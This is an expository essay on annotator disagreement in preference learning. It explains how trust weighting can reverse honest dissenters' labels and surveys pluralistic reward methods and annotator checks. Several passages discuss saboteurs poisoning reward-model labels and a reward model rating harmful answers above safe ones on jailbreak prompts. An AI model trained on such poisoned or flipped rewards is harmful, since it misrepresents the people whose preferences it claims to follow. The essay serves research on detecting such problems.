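AI judges would be easier to study because each can label thousands of pairs under a known identity. RE-PO's UltraFeedback experiments used automated labels but learned one reliability for the whole data set, and no RE-PO or RGPO experiment gave several AI judges separate weights. The same formulas would apply, but judges built from similar language models might share a preference for long or confident answers. Their agreement would then make them all look reliable, even when they made the same mistake.

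## When is a persistent dissenter wrong, and when just different?

Reversing an annotator's labels makes sense only if everyone should be judging by the same reward, steady disagreement with that reward is a mistake, and the opposite label is correct. All three conditions hold when a display swaps the two clips. None may hold for an honest annotator with different tastes, who could still produce exactly the same labels. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that negative trust suits only annotators who share an underlying objective, and that where people hold legitimately different values, flipping a dissenter's labels could override valid preferences.

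How serious this is depends on the task. A robot arm that has to open a door is a very different case from a chatbot that has to tell jokes without giving offence.

### What flipping assumes

When a robot is trained to open a door, whoever commissioned it has already decided that the door should open. An annotator who would rather keep it shut doesn't get to change that goal, so robotics researchers can reasonably assume a single reward. A chatbot's developer could also settle whether certain jokes are acceptable by banning them. Without such a rule, annotators may have different rewards, and no single reward will fit them all. Shen, Yao and colleagues show in *MiCRo* that when preferences come from a mixture of subgroups, a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error. Huang and colleagues' method, RGPO, assumes that each comparison has a true preference behind it, although they say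 this isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer.

Steady disagreement can be informative even when the goal is clear. If three annotators check only whether the door opens, a fourth who marks down attempts that wrench the handle has noticed something the others missed. When annotators judge offensiveness, it is often impossible to tell a different standard from a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts in HateXplain, a data set with three annotators per post. When the annotators split two to one, the dissenter may have a different threshold or may have misread the post.

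Reversing a sincere preference can also produce a reward that matches nobody's preferences. Suppose three annotators like edgy jokes and a fourth doesn't, so the fourth's trust has fallen to −1. They then compare a joke about disability with a joke about the weather. The three are indifferent and choose at random, while the fourth prefers the weather joke by a gap of 2. Only the fourth annotator's labels favor one joke on average, and training reverses them. If the model is free to fit these labels, it therefore puts the disability joke ahead by 0.39.

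### Three annotators who want brevity and one who wants detail

Suppose four annotators compare chatbot answers that differ only in length. Three prefer the brief answer by a gap of 2 and choose it 88% of the time. The fourth prefers the detailed answer just as strongly and chooses the brief one 12% of the time. A 3R1A pool produces the same labels, so TTP's initial vote favours brevity and the fourth annotator's trust turns negative. From then on, each time this person chooses a detailed answer, training counts it as a vote for the brief one.

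The learned gap settles at 2, as if all four annotators had wanted brevity. Uniform weighting would give a gap of 0.80, which at least reflects some disagreement among the annotators. The fourth annotator can't correct the result by giving more labels, because the learner counts each honest choice of the detailed answer as further evidence that brevity is better.

Negative trust can also reverse an annotator's evidence on matters where everyone agrees. Suppose the answers also differ in accuracy, and all four annotators value accuracy but give it half the weight they give length. In each pair, one answer is more accurate by one point and one is briefer by one point, with every combination equally common. The majority's reward gap is the accuracy difference plus twice the brevity difference, and the fourth annotator's is the accuracy difference minus twice the brevity difference. If the learned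 reward matches the majority's, the fourth annotator's trust settles at about −0.55. When this annotator later compares two equally long answers and picks the more accurate one, that choice counts as evidence for the less accurate one.

Chance can determine which annotator's labels are reversed in training. If half of users prefer short responses and half prefer long ones, a random pool of four annotators has a 50% chance of containing exactly one dissenter, who is equally likely to prefer either length.

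### What do annotators disagree about?

Length is in fact the most common source of disagreement in two collections of human preferences. *Diverging Preferences* examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% and 24% of pairs, respectively. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and assigned one or more causes to each:

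| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Annotators in MultiPref also often disagreed about refusals. Some wanted the model to answer a risky question, others wanted it to decline, and others disagreed about how it should decline.

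These percentages are based on the researchers' interpretations, since the annotators did not explain their choices. Three researchers who classified the same pairs agreed only moderately. Still, errors are a small enough share of the disagreements that treating all disagreement as noise is hard to defend.

The study classified individual pairs, so it doesn't show how often the same annotator dissents. Someone who likes long answers may agree with the majority on most other questions. On a broad collection of prompts, that annotator's trust parameter would therefore usually fall without turning negative. The risk of reversal is greater in a narrow task, where nearly every pair involves the same disputed question.

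Some evidence suggests that dissent about harm is stable. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected ratings of prompts' harmfulness, along with information about the annotators. Predictions tailored to each annotator were significantly more accurate than predictions based on the consensus. Tailoring would not have improved accuracy if departures from the consensus were only random errors. The annotators were all in the United States and the prompts were in English, so the range of views was probably narrower than among users worldwide.

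### Does removing inconsistent annotators change the majority?

Some labels express no real preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one person rated the harm of a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems at 100, and rated an equivalent request in different words at 0. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

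Their best-known result is that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The filter was much broader than this suggests. It worked as follows:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm.
2. For each annotator and theme, the researchers calculated how much the ratings varied and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. A high ratio counted as inconsistency.
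3. They split the annotators at the median ratio, so the filter removed half of them.
4. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50.

Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the full pool's label on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or about 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published 18.6% is close to 28 out of 150, so it probably adds the two counts. If so, it measures how often the two halves disagree with each other, not the effect of keeping only the more consistent half. Removing a random half would also change some labels. With 100 annotators, a random half's share of "harmful" ratings typically differs from the full pool's by about five percentage points, enough to change the label on a closely divided prompt.

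The measure of inconsistency compares ratings of different prompts on the same theme, so a careful annotator who sees one privacy question as innocent and another as dangerous can look less consistent than one who objects to the whole subject. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so a filter intended to improve reliability also changed which opinion prevailed. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the difference as a bias in unstable judgements towards permissiveness. The filter may instead have removed people who are more permissive because they judge each request on its details.

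### Giving a minority its own reward

The weights that *Crowd-PrefRL* gives annotators can also reveal groups with a different goal. Its spectral meta-learner bases the weights on how annotators agree with one another, using the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of their labels. Chhan and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-legged robot, using 15 annotators. Eleven wanted the robot to move forward, and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights separated the two groups, with the dividing line near zero.

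A clustering algorithm found the two groups, of 110 and 40 annotators, without being told how many groups to expect. Combining the labels within each group gave almost no errors for the majority and about 1% for the minority. A developer could use those labels to train two reward models, one for each group. But if the program combines all the labels without separating the groups first, any negative weights reverse the minority's votes, as negative trust does in TTP.

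The groups disappeared later in training because the robot had learned to move forward and jump at the same time, so its better attempts pleased everyone. This suggests that some minorities need better options more than a separate reward.

The method requires every annotator to judge every pair, and most of them to share a goal. It also requires the dissenters to form a group, because a single dissenter among four annotators is hard to tell from a faulty one. It cannot identify motive. The spectral method's inventors used it to detect cartels, small groups that try to steer the answer away from the truth, but Chhan and colleagues redefined a cartel as any minority that consistently differs. Several saboteurs working together could therefore receive their own reward model.

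### Mixing several rewards

*PrefMoE*, which weights several reward models according to the trajectory, uses four of them, called experts. The total reward for a trajectory τ is

R(τ) = Σ g_k(τ) R_k(τ),

where the weights g_k add up to 1. On one task, an expert seemed to specialise in a stable gait and another in forward progress.

The weights don't depend on who is judging, so PrefMoE can apply different standards to different kinds of movement but still gives each movement a single reward. In the answer-length example, it could not give brief answers a high reward for three people and a low one for the fourth.

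Its results partly support the reply from robotics. When a robot arm had to close a window, Yuan and colleagues report almost no disagreement between annotators, and the four experts did no better than one. The four experts also didn't help when the arm had to open a door, where success depends mainly on making contact with the door. On running and walking tasks, with labels from 100 people, four experts raised the average score from 77.4 to 84.3. With labels from only 10 people and the same number of pairs, the advantage almost vanished. People seem to agree about whether a window is closed but not about what makes a good run, although the larger pool may also have included more careless annotators.

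PrefMoE doesn't need annotator identities, but it needs enough varied data to train several experts. Yuan and colleagues tested it with extra random label flips, not with annotators who persistently opposed the goal. One expert could in principle learn a saboteur's preferences for a particular kind of trajectory. Developers might not notice, because researchers rarely examine what the hidden components of such models represent (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026).

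### Learning how much opinions vary

Even if all annotators are honest, their labels may not show which option is best for people overall. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of students each lose 1 point from seeing this information and 20% each gain 10. Including it helps on average, but 80% of labels favour leaving it out.

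The labels record which answer each student prefers, not how much the choice matters to them. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, ordinary preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, which is each option's average probability of beating another option.

Distributional preference learning gives each option a range of rewards. In one version, option A has a mean reward μ_A and a standard deviation σ_A, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

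Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. A wide range indicates that something missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity or aim, affects how people judge that option. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons that some annotators had made for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The share of variation that the answers themselves explained was 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the mixture.

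A developer can then favour answers that score well even at the low end of their range of scores. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. Ranking answers by the first percentile of their range reduced that rate to 13% in one version of the method. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

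Disputed pairs are harder to detect when the annotators' aims differ less clearly. *Diverging Preferences* measured how often a model rated a disputed pair as more divisive than a pair the annotators agreed on, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models scored between 44% and 49%, and the best distributional models scored 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2.

This approach needs no annotator identities, but it can't tell a minority's objections from sabotage. Suppose one annotator in four marks down every attempt that opens the door. The first percentile of scores is then low for successful attempts, because of the saboteur, as well as for failed attempts, which everyone else marks down. A robot trained to avoid low scores would gain little by opening the door.

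### Checks that could separate the cases

Repeating questions helps identify people who are guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of 10,000 items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But they point out that consistency checks cannot detect someone who steadily interprets a criterion differently. Such a person gives the same answers each time, as does someone with a reversed display.

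A more useful check is to include pairs that the suspected disagreement doesn't affect. For the annotator who likes detail, such a pair could be two equally long answers, one with an obvious error. Someone who merely likes detail will pick the correct answer, while someone with a reversed display will pick the wrong one. If the true reward gap is 2, the majority choice over five such pairs distinguishes the two kinds of annotator nearly 99% of the time.

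| Annotator | Same pair shown again | Equal length, one obvious error | Asked to explain the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | Often changes answer | Right half the time | Gives no stable reason |
| Has a reversed display | Usually repeats answer | Usually wrong | Describes the other answer |
| Prefers detail | Usually repeats answer | Usually right | Gives a reason that fits |
| Sabotages the labels | Can repeat answer | Can be right or wrong | Can invent a reason |

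The equivalent check for the door-opening robot is to compare a clear success with a clear failure. An annotator who objects to the robot wrenching the handle should still prefer an attempt that opens the door gently to one where the arm never reaches the door.

Sabotage remains the hardest case, because a saboteur can answer the check questions honestly and lie only on the questions they want to influence. Asking annotators for their reasons makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Other evidence, such as whether several accounts belong to the same person, would have to come from outside the labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes telling genuine variation from error as an unsolved practical problem, and urges developers to publish each annotator's labels so that others can investigate.

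Until someone has run such checks, a learner could set a dissenter's trust to zero instead of letting it go negative. In a 3R1A pool, this would keep three quarters of the information available on close pairs. It would also prevent the learner from counting an honest dislike of a joke in the joke's favor, though the dissenter would have no influence on the reward.
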